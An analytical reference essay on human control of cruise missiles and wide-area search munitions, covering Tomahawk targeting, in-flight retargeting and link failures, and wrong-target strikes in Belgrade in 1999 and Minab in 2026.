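# Human control of cruise missiles and wide-area search munitions

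## What one-way munitions are and where people can control them

A one-way munition is a guided weapon that flies to its target and destroys itself in the attack. Cruise missiles are the best-known kind. Most one-way munitions steer themselves once in the air, for a few minutes to several hours, so people control them mostly beforehand, when they design the weapon, choose what it will hit and decide whether to fire it. Governments, military researchers and campaigners disagree about how much control this gives people, especially when the weapon's own sensors pick out the target.

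The word "munition" implies single use. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, that a shell, bomb, missile or torpedo works once, while weapon systems generally stay in service.

A cruise missile is a one-way munition that flies under power like an aircraft, usually to a target that someone chose before launch. A wide-area search munition flies to an area and uses its sensors to look for a type of target, such as a tank or a radar. A loitering munition can wait over an area before attacking. Some designs wait for an operator to approve the strike, while others attack as soon as their sensors find a match. These categories overlap. The Israeli Harpy is both a loitering munition and a wide-area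 search munition, because it circles until it detects a radar that meets its criteria and then dives into it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes the Harpy as essentially a loitering cruise missile.

News reports tend to call all of these weapons drones. A reusable armed drone such as the American Reaper, however, fires its missiles and flies home. In *Clear Warning*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, James Page uses this difference to separate drones, which crews recover and reuse, from loitering munitions, which nobody recovers after a strike. Other writers prefer the term "one-way attack drone", and Drone Wars' *Small drones, big problem* treats loitering munitions as a subset of that category. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann objects to the term in Missile Matters' *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones*. He points out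 that the Iranian Shahed-136 meets NATO's definition of a missile, since it propels itself and follows a controlled course, and that it differs from a cruise missile mainly in having a cheaper engine, simpler guidance and a smaller warhead. For human control, the one-way trip matters more than the name. A Reaper crew with doubts about a target can bring the aircraft back with its weapons still on board. A cruise missile burns fuel throughout its flight, so the longer its operator waits for better information, the fewer places it can still reach.

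Nothing corrects the path of unguided shells and bombs once they are fired or dropped. According to CNAS, half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from the aim point, and air commanders sent up to 1,000 bombers at a time to make a hit likely. Guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less at any range, so the choice of aim point matters much more.

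### A particular target, or a type of target and an area

The most important difference between these weapons for human control is what a person has chosen by the time of launch. Scharre and Horowitz write that with most guided munitions, the person launching the weapon knows which target it will strike and has decided to destroy that target. The weapon may fly to a location, as cruise missiles usually do, often by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Or it may home on a signature, such as the noise of a ship's propeller or the heat of an engine. The person who launches a search munition instead chooses only a type of target and an area, and does not know which radar or tank the weapon will hit, or whether it will find one.

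Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, argues in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that autonomous weapons raise legal and ethical problems because their users do not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. It quotes a description of such weapons as working from a generalised "target profile".

Search munitions need not have more sophisticated sensors than other missiles. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes on enemy radars. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays up for about four and a half minutes. Anyone who fired it without a particular radar in mind would almost certainly waste it. The Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, so it can spend at least 2.7 hours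 in the air, which is long enough to search for a radar. Both weapons target radars, and most of the difference in what their users must know comes from flight time and fuel.

Some weapons fall between the two groups. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes artillery shells, among them the German SMArt 155, that open over a chosen area, search it for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strike the first match. A commander sets the area shortly before firing and has no control after that. An American bomb works similarly, releasing 40 small "skeets" that each look for an armoured vehicle. Scharre and Horowitz count such weapons among those with a human-chosen target, because they fly so briefly that they are useless unless whoever launches them already knows of a group of vehicles below. Article 36 stresses that the sensor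 makes the final selection. Both descriptions are accurate, since a person chose the group and the sensor chose the vehicle. The distinction between a particular target and a target type therefore seems to be partly a matter of degree, and it depends on the size of the area and the length of the search.

### Three control loops

When a machine does the flying, engineers call the person's remaining job supervisory control. The person sets goals and steps in from time to time, through a computer that reports back and carries out commands. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) divides control of an unmanned aircraft into three nested loops. It counts cruise missiles and search munitions as "one-way UAVs", so the scheme applies to both.

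A cruise missile flying to a bunker is controlled through three nested loops. The innermost, motion control, keeps the missile in stable flight with constant small corrections. The next, navigation, takes it from waypoint to waypoint, gets it to the target on time and keeps it out of defended or forbidden airspace. The outermost, mission management, covers deciding whether the bunker is still the right target and whether another target now matters more. Alongside all three loops, a person or a computer has to keep checking that the missile's systems are working.

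Because the control loops are nested, a failure in an inner loop disrupts the loops outside it. A missile that has lost stable flight cannot follow its route, and a missile off its route will not reach the bunker, however carefully someone chose it. Similarly, an operator who has to fly a vehicle by hand has little attention left for navigation and less for judgment about the mission. Cummings and colleagues attribute numerous crashes of the Predator drone to operators who prioritized these tasks wrongly. In a modern one-way munition, computers run the two inner loops, and any role a person has during flight is in mission management.

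Cummings and colleagues wrote in 2007 that this outer loop calls for judgment and abstract reasoning that automation generally could not supply. Search munitions, however, settle part of a mission question (what to hit) without such reasoning, by matching a shape or a heat source against a stored description.

### Levels of automation

Each loop can be more or less automatic. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for this in 1978, and Cummings and colleagues condensed it to six by merging levels that worked alike for their purposes. They combined levels 7 to 10 into one because the person can take no action at any of them.

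| Condensed level | Original levels | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| II | 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses |
| III | 3 | Offers a selection of options | Chooses from the selection |
| IV | 4 and 5 | Proposes one action and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
| V | 6 | Proposes one action and carries it out when the time for a veto runs out | Can veto within that time |
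| VI | 7 to 10 | Decides and acts | Has no part in the decision |

At level IV, management by consent, a computer proposes an attack and the weapon carries it out only if the operator approves. At level V, management by exception, the weapon carries out the proposed attack unless the operator refuses, so it attacks even if the operator is too busy, distracted or unsure to respond. Level IV requires an answer to every proposal, however, and an operator with many vehicles can run out of time to give them.

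The Patriot, an American system that fires missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles, has been used in combat under control by exception, in which the computer's solution goes ahead unless an operator vetoes it. During the Iraq war it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Its operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution, and they did not. Cummings and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Automation bias probably contributed, but they also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong and that the crews lacked training, which left operators with little to base a veto on, whether or not they were biased.

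A weapon can sit at different levels in different loops. Based on a laboratory study of its operators, Cummings and colleagues rated the Tomahawk, the US Navy's land-attack cruise missile, at level VI for motion control and navigation and level IV for mission management. For a study of wide-area search munitions, they again gave level VI for motion control and navigation, but IV to V for mission management. They assigned these ratings after the fact and called them approximate, but the ratings still show why calling a missile "autonomous" is not very informative. The Tomahawk in the laboratory study flew and navigated without human involvement in the decisions, but still needed a person's approval for the mission.

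### Four points of control

People can control a one-way munition during design and testing, target approval and mission planning, launch, and flight. At each stage, they can know and change different things.

Designers can change almost anything about the weapon, but they do so with almost no knowledge of the particular attack. For a missile that flies to coordinates, their work mostly determines how accurately and reliably it gets there. For a search munition, it also determines what counts as a target. CNAS explains that the software compares what the sensor detects with a library of approved targets and does not start an attack on anything outside that library. But such software relies on indicators like heat or shape, and Article 36 warned that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might give off enough heat of the right kind to be mistaken for an armoured vehicle. Testers can find out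 how often that happens with the objects and terrain they think to try. The US Department of Defense requires a weapon with autonomous functions to perform properly under realistic conditions, and its policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, extends to guided munitions capable of automated target selection. No test can establish whether a particular truck will be a lawful target at the time of an attack because, as Article 36 notes, the same object may be a military objective in one place and a protected civilian object in another.

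People can use their knowledge of the place when they approve targets and plan missions. The planner of a cruise missile strike can study the building, ask who lives nearby, choose the route and reject the target. With a search munition, the planner controls the target type, the position and size of the search area, and the time allowed. Article 36 argues that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander should be able to know what else in the area the weapon might hit. This becomes harder as the area grows, because doubling the radius of a circular search area quadruples the ground to assess. A longer search also gives more people and vehicles time to enter.

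Launch is the last moment at which a person can stop any one-way munition simply by doing nothing. The person launching it has the latest intelligence, which starts to go out of date once the weapon leaves. A cruise missile may fly for several hours, so its controllers may have no current view of the target just before impact. Scharre and Horowitz write that the controllers rely on the nature of the target and a general sense of the likely harm to civilians around it. This is safer for a bunker than for a parked vehicle. People can also control a weapon by choosing when and in which direction to fire it. If a missile's seeker turns on only after launch, the pilot is supposed to fire so that only the intended aircraft will be in view when it does. This safeguard consists entirely of training and procedure, so inspecting the missile would not reveal it.

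In flight, control depends on a data link. A weapon without one is "fire and forget". Scharre and Horowitz note that this has been normal for projectiles since the sling and stone. With a link, as on the Block IV Tomahawk, an operator can send a missile already in the air to a different target. The operator still knows only what the link and other sources supply, and can act only while fuel and time remain. CNAS opposes any rule that would require such supervision for every weapon, citing the bomb with 40 skeets. The skeets attack within seconds of release, and watching each one would take 40 operators. Work adds that a blanket rule might push commanders back to less precise, unguided weapons. These objections are hard to answer for the skeets, but they are weaker for a missile with two hours still to fly. A person then has time to look again, provided the missile has a link and there is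 something new to see.

### The phrase "meaningful human control"

Article 36 put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate in 2013. The British government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, but a 2011 military doctrine note suggested that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensor data. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that a person sets some limits for even the most autonomous weapon, so "human control" alone rules out very little. It called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and the organisation took the idea to delegates at the UN talks on conventional weapons in Geneva in November 2013. The phrase spread faster than agreement on what it meant. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR,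 observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", leaving unclear whether they meant control over an attack, a weapon or certain of its functions. The experts' draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026, the United States rejected the term "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after states had failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, the International Committee of the Red Cross was still asking for binding rules to preserve "meaningful human control".

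## The Tomahawk cruise missile from target approval to impact

The Tomahawk is the US Navy's main missile for attacking targets on land. It is about six metres long, flies low and somewhat below the speed of sound, and carries a warhead in the 1,000-pound class. The Navy's fact file *Tomahawk Cruise Missile*, last updated in 2021, gives the missile's range as 1,600 km. Most of the people who shape a Tomahawk attack finish their work before launch.

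### Choosing and approving the target

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot and the lead author of the control-loop scheme, describes how American forces usually plan attacks on fixed targets, such as a command bunker that has stood in the same place for years. Analysts and weapons specialists spend days or weeks comparing ways to attack the target. A senior official then approves it after consulting a team of lawyers. The approval must respect distinction (attacking only military objectives) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain).

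Strike planners then fit the attack into a larger operation. Steve Froggett, a retired commander and former deputy manager of the Navy's ship-launched cruise missile programme, said after the 1991 Gulf War that planners chose the weapon and the time of arrival, and set a minimum acceptable chance of damage and limits on harm to the surroundings. About 300 officers in Riyadh, six of them from the Navy, did this mostly by hand. Their daily order ran to several hundred pages and reached the fleet late.

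Cummings argues that people have the most meaningful control over such missions at final target approval. She writes that missiles sent against fixed, well-mapped targets go wrong only when a person picks the wrong target or enters the wrong information. That seems too strong, since by Froggett's count about 85% of the Tomahawks fired in 1991 hit their targets, and human error is unlikely to explain all the misses. But she is probably right about where control lies, because a ship's crew has little means of checking whether the building at a set of coordinates is what the target file says it is. An error in the file is therefore likely to remain uncorrected when the missile hits.

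### Planning the route and loading the mission

Mission planners plot a route to the approved target. They choose the waypoints, keep the missile away from air defences where they can, and decide which direction it will come from when it dives on the target.

The direction matters because misses do not scatter evenly. In 1995 LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues, in *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management*, described prototype software that treats the likely impact point as a two-dimensional normal distribution and draws the buildings around the target as polygons. The chance of hitting a given building is then the integral of the distribution over its polygon:

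P(hit) = ∬ f(x, y) dx dy

Here f is the probability density of an impact at the point (x, y), which changes with the missile's heading and dive angle. A planner can try several headings and pick one where a miss would probably land in a car park rather than on the flats next door. The calculation covers only the structures someone has drawn and does not show who is inside them.

In 1991 planners did all this ashore, well before a mission was needed, and sent the result to ships on magnetic media or electronically. The weapon control system that the Navy began installing in 2004 allowed the firing ship to plan missions as well. *Tomahawk Cruise Missile Control* (Urioste 2004), an article from the system's maker, Lockheed Martin, presents this mainly as a way to save time. Lieutenant Byrnes, strike officer on the destroyer that tested the system, wrote in a note for the U.S. Naval Institute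 (2005) that a crew could plan and carry out a mission within minutes of receiving the task. A target attacked that quickly cannot get the weeks of study that Cummings describes, so the amount of human judgment behind a Tomahawk strike can vary greatly.

### Launch and navigation

The tasking authority, the headquarters that assigns the strike, orders the launch. The ship's crew prepares and fires the missile. A booster lifts it out of the launcher, and within seconds it is cruising on its own engine. Computers now run the two inner control loops, flight and navigation.

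The missile tracks its position mainly by inertial navigation. Instruments measure each acceleration and turn, and a computer adds them up from the launch point. Small errors accumulate, so the estimated position drifts. Satellite positioning (GPS) corrects the estimate wherever the receiver gets a good signal. Terrain matching also corrects it. The missile measures the rise and fall of the ground below, compares this profile with a stored grid of elevations, and calculates its position on the grid.

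Near the target, a camera photographs the ground and software lines the picture up with a stored image. Froggett explains that maps in the early 1990s could put a place up to about 18 metres from its true position, which was too far off for an attack, so planners measured the target's position relative to the scene in the stored image. If a map put both a crossroads in that scene and the target bunker 15 metres too far east, the distance between them would still be right, and a missile that had matched the crossroads could fly that distance and reach the bunker. If the picture and the stored image do not match well enough, the missile gets no correction and may be less accurate, so planners prefer scenes that change little over time.

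None of these methods involves recognising the target. "The missile flies to a point in space and blows up," as Froggett put it. If the soldiers left the bunker an hour earlier and a family moved in, the missile would fly the same course.

Software does make some choices in flight. It adjusts the missile's speed to meet an assigned arrival time, and it keeps Tomahawks from flying into each other. Collisions became a real danger in the 1990s, when GPS made missiles on a shared route follow it much more exactly. Pollack, Ferguson and Chrysostomou (1997), in *Tomahawk Deconfliction*, calculated the risk for two missiles as the chance that one overtakes the other, times the chance that they collide as they pass. For N missiles entering the route τ seconds apart, every pair adds to the risk, and the chance of at least one collision is approximately:

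P(N) = 1 − exp[−Σ (N − i) · p(iτ)], summed from i = 1 to N − 1

Here p(iτ) is the collision risk for two missiles that start iτ seconds apart. Twenty missiles make 190 pairs, and over a long shared route the collision probabilities reached 10 percent or more. The remedy was software that gives each missile its own small offset from the planned route, designed to require as little work as possible from Navy personnel. Nobody approves these offsets, but this autonomy seems harmless because the target stays the same.

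### What the Block IV missile changed

Operators could not call back the Tomahawks of 1991 once they were in the air. Byrnes notes that the earlier generation could abort a mission by itself if its chance of destroying the target was too low, but this check could not show that the target had become the wrong one.

The Block IV missile, or Tactical Tomahawk, entered service in 2004 with a two-way satellite link. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, an earlier paper on designing software for the missile's operators, pointed out that the Navy would need a system of human control where none had existed. The result was the Tomahawk Strike Network. The network has a strike controller, a missile controller, and a channel controller who monitors the messages, according to the Naval Air Systems Command's announcement *Destroyer USS MILIUS Launches Tomahawk IV in West Coast Test*. In Byrnes's account,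 controllers send orders to the missile when the tasking authority directs them to. A commander decides on a change of target, and the person at the console transmits it.

A controller can ask the missile for its estimated distance and time to the target, its probability of destroying the target, and the results of its self-tests. The controller can also order a photograph of the ground along the route. To change the mission, Byrnes lists three kinds of message, which differ mostly in how much planning stands behind them:

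- A flex message switches the missile to an outcome that planners loaded before launch, such as an alternate target or a detour around a new air defence site. The missile can hold 15 alternate targets.
- A retarget message supplies a newly planned last part of the mission, with its own route and target.
- An aimpoint update supplies little more than a new target location. The missile turns and flies straight there, without regard to enemy defences, the height of the terrain or airspace restrictions.

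The aimpoint update is the quickest of these. Whoever sends one must either make the checks that a route planner would have made, including whether a hill is in the missile's path, or decide to skip them.

The missile can also loiter. Byrnes describes a scenario in which one missile strikes its target while a second circles nearby. The second then flies over the target and sends back a picture, and if the damage looks insufficient, the crew redirects a missile to strike again. His list of messages includes none that simply calls off an attack, though he does not present the list as complete. Since the missile accepts any GPS coordinates, a controller could presumably send it into the sea or empty desert.

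The 1995 prototype by LoPresto and colleagues could rank possible diversions for the operator. It ranked plans higher if they needed no extra launches, moved few missiles and took them from low-priority targets. Its first version used management by consent, but the designers also planned a "passive" mode, which would apply management by exception to the top-ranked plan. They thought this mode might suit a missile close to its branch point, where the routes to two targets divide, although the operator would also have the least time there to notice a bad plan.

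Their last mode needed no operator. One measure they suggested for the computer to minimise was the squared difference between the expected and required probability of damage at each target, weighted by the target's priority. The formula has no term for civilians. Another part of the project, which calculated hits on nearby buildings, could have supplied some of the missing information, but in 1995 it was still a separate program. These design ideas for the missile's successor show that a satellite link can serve automatic control as easily as human control, but they do not show how the Navy set up the system it later fielded.

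### One retargeting, step by step

*Tomahawk Asymmetric & Time Sensitive Strike* (Thumm, 2009), a briefing on the Navy's programme, describes a test in which a team on the ground supplied a new target for a missile carrying an inert warhead.

Planners had loaded a primary route, an alternate route and the branch point between them. They had also given the special forces team handheld devices with precise reference images of the area. Once launched, the missile sent a status message every ten minutes and others when certain events occurred. The firing ship also sent the missile a status request.

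The team then picked out a new target from satellite imagery and pictures taken by a small Raven drone, and measured its coordinates. It sent the coordinates to the commander of the Third Fleet in a nine-line message, a standard format for requesting a strike. The fleet headquarters sent the new aimpoint to the missile by satellite, and the missile left its route and hit that point. Another drone photographed the result.

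The controllers would have received confirmation from the missile's own messages. The missile was set to report every type of event except the completion of a planned turn, so it presumably also reported accepting the new route. Such a message confirms that the missile has new coordinates, but not that they are correct.

The team knew the most about the target but had no authority to redirect the missile. That authority belonged to the headquarters, which knew the target mainly through the team's message and pictures. The two can be very far apart. In a 2015 test that UPI (2015) reported, a missile sent back a photograph and circled over California until controllers in Bahrain gave it a new aimpoint. Both tests followed a plan and took place on American ranges with no enemy. They show that the procedure can work but provide little evidence of how often it would work in a war.

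### A time budget

At about 880 km/h, a Tomahawk covers 14.7 km a minute, and a 1,600 km flight lasts about 110 minutes. Time spent circling, or flying on while people discuss what to do, counts toward the same 110 minutes.

After t minutes in the air, the missile has 1,600 − 14.7t km of range left. Its margin is this remaining range minus the distance to a new target. If the margin is negative, the missile cannot reach that target.

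The missile's course determines how fast the margin shrinks while a controller decides. If the missile is flying straight towards the new target, the margin stays the same, because the remaining range and the distance to the target fall at the same rate. If it is flying across, so that the distance stays about the same, the margin shrinks by 14.7 km each minute. If it is flying directly away, the margin shrinks by 29.3 km each minute, because the missile uses up range and adds to the distance at the same time. The new order must also arrive before the missile hits its original target.

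Imagine four missiles in the air when someone reports a mobile launcher. For simplicity, all four are flying across.

| Missile | Minutes flown | Range left | Distance to launcher | Margin lasts | Original impact in | Last moment to divert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1,307 km | 600 km | 48 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| B | 60 | 720 km | 450 km | 18 min | 25 min | 18 min |
| C | 75 | 500 km | 400 km | 7 min | 20 min | 7 min |
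| D | 90 | 280 km | 150 km | 9 min | 4 min | 4 min |

If the order arrives immediately, any of the four can reach the launcher's position. If it arrives after five minutes, three can. After ten minutes, two can, and after twenty, only A can.

The launcher may also leave before a missile arrives. Suppose it will drive off in half an hour. A needs 41 minutes to get there and B needs 31, so both are already too late. C needs 27 minutes and D needs 10. If the commander spends five minutes checking the report, D will have hit its original target and C will arrive two minutes after the launcher has left. The check may be worthwhile, but after it no missile in the air can reach the launcher in time.

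Real margins are probably tighter, because routes bend around defences and satellite messages take time to arrange. At cruising speed, the missile flies 147 km in the ten minutes after a position report, although a controller can estimate its current position or request an update. Loitering for half an hour at that speed uses 440 km of range. The manufacturer's page, RTX's *Modern, mature, powerful*, says the missile can loiter "for hours". At 880 km/h the published range allows less than two hours of flight in total, so the missile must either slow down considerably to loiter or have more endurance than the published range implies.

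Turning a missile away from a bad target is much easier than finding it a good one. The distance to the launcher no longer matters, and the only deadline is the original time of impact. The controller could turn A away from its original target at any point in the next 30 minutes, B in the next 25 and C in the next 20. This seems the strongest argument that the link adds to human control. It also partly addresses the concern of Cummings, who doubts that people have meaningful control when they must absorb a great deal of information under time pressure. Her doubt applies most when a commander is hurrying to attack something new. A commander who learns that there are children in the building needs less analysis to decide, provided the news arrives in time and the link works.

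### When the link fails

In one cycle of development tests, the link worked only half the time, a Navy official said in a symposium talk reported by Flight International. He blamed a slow modem with only three channels and the military's system for sharing satellites, in which a separate controller assigns each transmission and enforces time limits. Later tests went better, but a few successful demonstrations are not enough to establish a failure rate. An enemy can also jam the link, and might jam GPS as well. The missile can still steer by terrain and scene matching if it loses GPS, and it can navigate without the link, but it cannot then receive new orders.

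The Navy does not appear to have published a rule for what a Block IV missile does when it loses contact, but the missile's design suggests fairly clearly that it carries on and attacks the last target it accepted. The whole mission is loaded before launch, and earlier Tomahawks flew such missions to the end without any link. The missile leaves its planned route only if it receives a message, and no published description mentions a message it needs in order to continue.

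A Tomahawk mission can need a person's approval before launch and for every change of target, but after launch the original attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it. This is much closer to management by exception, though if the link breaks, nobody can veto the attack and it continues. The Navy could have chosen a missile that ditches itself when it loses contact, but an enemy could then defeat a whole salvo with a jammer, which is presumably why a navy would not want that design.

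It is not clear from public accounts whether a missile that loses contact while loitering resumes its mission or circles until it runs out of fuel. If the link fails just after a controller sends a new aimpoint, the controller is left unsure whether the missile is flying to the old aimpoint or the new one. The controller might then waste a second missile by sending it to the new target, or leave that target untouched by holding back.

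Even with a perfect link, operators learn little from the missile about who is at the target. Status messages describe the missile's own condition, so they would not reveal that the target building is full of refugees. The camera can show damage or vehicles, but mostly on ground the missile has already passed over, and it cannot show who is inside a building. That information has to come from a drone, a person nearby or some other source, and somebody has to connect it with this particular missile before impact.

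### Current versions and recent use

The Navy has been upgrading its Block IV missiles to Block V since 2020. According to the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, the upgrade includes a new communications architecture and the ability to attack targets where GPS is degraded or denied. U.S. Navy budget papers once called it "Anti-Access, Area Denial", the military's term for defences that keep an opponent out, so the Navy evidently expected to face stronger enemies than in 1991. Janes' *USN completes first Tomahawk Block V firings* describes how the first two Block V test missiles both changed course in mid-flight. The Navy tested newer planning and control software in 2023 and 2024. DOT&E lists simulated strikes, simulated flights and one live flight, so most of the evidence comes from simulation.

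A further version, Block Va, carries a seeker for attacking ships. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a programme page from December 2025, still listed it as a future capability. A seeker shifts part of the control to the missile, whose own sensor finds the target at the end of the flight, as it did on the anti-ship Tomahawk of the 1980s. The link can also guide a missile to a moving ship. *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet* (Druce, Grebe and Brewer, 2018) describes a test in January 2015 in which an unmodified Block IV missile intercepted a moving ship. An outside source tracked the ship, and a control system on the network sent the missile new aimpoints to keep it on an intercept course. This method lets people choose the ship and follow it to the end, but the attack depends on the link throughout.

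According to the Pentagon, an American submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawks at the Iranian nuclear site at Isfahan in June 2025. *Is the US running out of Tomahawk missiles?* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that 850 or more were fired in just over a month of the 2026 war with Iran. NAVAIR had counted a little over 2,300 in all combat since 1991, so the Navy fired the equivalent of more than a third of that total in about five weeks, or roughly 25 a day. The destroyer Michael Murphy fired more at targets in Iran on June 10, 2026, according to *US Navy's destroyer fires Tomahawk missile during strikes on Iran* (Bahtić, 2026). These launch counts don't show how often anyone diverted a missile in flight.

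The Army now fires Tomahawks too. *U.S. Army Anti-A2/AD, Maritime Strike Unit Fires Tomahawk Missile* (Lariosa, 2026) covers a launch by a unit under European Command. Heavy use has also strained supplies. In November 2026 the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told senators that the service was recoding expired munitions and firing them, according to *US Navy used expired munitions during Iran war, Cao says* (Ceder, 2026). An official who approves a strike relies on estimates of how likely the weapon is to work and where it will land, and those estimates may no longer be accurate for a missile past its certified life.

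## Accurate strikes on the wrong target

A weapon that steers to coordinates hits whatever is there. If someone gets the coordinates wrong or misidentifies the building, the weapon's accuracy makes it more likely that the wrong people die. American forces made a mistake of this kind in Belgrade in 1999 and, on the evidence so far, in the Iranian city of Minab in 2026. In both cases people chose and approved the target before the attack, the stage at which Cummings thinks human control is most meaningful.

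### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Late on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff, according to *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (Pickering, 1999), the explanation a senior American diplomat gave the Chinese government that June.

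These weapons were 2,000-pound JDAMs, bombs that have no engine and use satellite positioning to steer to set coordinates as they fall. An aircraft has to carry a JDAM most of the way, whereas a cruise missile covers the distance itself. But both go to a point that someone entered beforehand, so a Tomahawk with the same coordinates would have flown to the same building.

The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supported the Yugoslav military. Cummings's article in Technology and Society describes it as a warehouse about 500 yards from the embassy, while the official accounts describe it as a headquarters office building about 300 metres away. An office building in a large city is harder to recognise in a picture than an oil refinery, which made the target harder to find.

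CIA officers had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the military needed coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer looked at three maps, none of which marked the directorate, and then estimated the location. Pickering described the method:

1. The officer marked three buildings with known addresses on a 1997 US government map: two hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. All were about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti.
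2. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings across to Bulevar Umetnosti.
3. The officer assumed that house numbers on Bulevar Umetnosti lined up with those on the parallel streets, and worked out from this where number 2 should be.

This method works only if parallel streets have the same numbering sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. Several of these assumptions were wrong, and the officer placed the target at the embassy, which stood on a small side street. Soldiers use such techniques to get a rough position in the field. The officer's estimate was off by about a thousand feet, far more than a guided weapon usually misses by.

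### Why the reviews missed the error

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, described the failed reviews to a congressional committee in July 1999. According to his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), the CIA considered the target at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had located it. The agency had little practice at nominating targets, and The Independent reported that this was the only one it nominated in the war. The file sent to the military contained no caution about the location, so reviewers at the US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate.

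European Command checked the coordinates against a database, in a process Tenet called circular. The database entry came from the same original estimate as the coordinates, so the check could show only that the two matched.

Staff also looked for protected sites near the target. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at its old address, some four miles away, although it had moved in 1996. A separate "no-hit list" of buildings to avoid repeated the error because, Pickering explained, the agencies had not compiled it independently of the target database. Satellite images showed no flags or seals on the building. The correct address was in the Belgrade phone book, and American officials had visited the new embassy, but no one asked them because the staff were not looking for an embassy.

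In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Deputy Defense Secretary Hamre (1999) said that senior officers giving final approval asked whether the target was legitimate, what destroying it would achieve and what else the attack might damage. They did not normally ask how its location had been determined. They may therefore have judged the directorate soundly as a target without learning that it was in a different building from the one to be struck.

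### Could anyone have stopped the bombs?

One intelligence officer came close to catching the error. His job had nothing to do with targeting, but he heard of the nomination by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block away from the chosen building. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. That evening he found information that supported his doubt, but he left for a training course without passing it on.

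He returned on the afternoon of Friday 7 May, learned that the building was on that night's list, and called Naples again, but the bomber was already on its way. The officers in Europe later said they had thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. Nobody took the question to a senior commander.

The bombs fell at 5.46 p.m. Washington time, so the officer had less than six hours after getting back. That is still far longer than a Tomahawk stays in the air, and a bomber crew can bring its weapons home. The strike went ahead because the doubt never reached anyone who could act on it. Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the committee, argued that the officer's success would not have shown that the system worked. That seems right, since the officer knew about the target only by luck.

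After release there was almost no chance of correcting the error. A bomb dropped from 12,000 metres takes about 50 seconds to reach the ground, ignoring air resistance, and these bombs had no link for redirecting them. Cummings notes that some weapons send back pictures until impact, so an operator who realises that the coordinates are wrong might have a moment to steer the weapon away. In Belgrade a picture would probably not have helped, because it would have shown what everyone expected to see, an unmarked office building at night. Only a viewer who already knew the embassy's new address could have noticed the error.

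### Who took the blame

Tenet accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence failure. Hamre said it was not only an intelligence failure, because the Defense Department drops the bombs and is responsible for its own procedures. He found no intentional wrongdoing, and Pickering said the bomber's crew bore no responsibility. In April 2000, after an internal review, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. All these accounts come from the government that carried out the bombing, and China called the American explanation unconvincing.

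Cummings, who wants people to certify targets and weapons in advance, writes that the line of accountability in such cases is "quite clear". It is clear who had the authority to approve the target, but less clear who should have caught the mistake, because each reviewer relied on work that an earlier one had apparently checked. Tenet said that no single person or organisation had caused the mistake.

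### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold its findings on the attack until after the November elections. Most of what is known therefore comes from journalists, outside researchers and unnamed officials.

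The number of deaths is uncertain. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Airwars put the total between 157 and 168. News organisations have also reported higher figures, including one of 168 children and 14 adults, which they attributed to Iranian state media. The Airwars count seems the most reliable because it is based on named victims.

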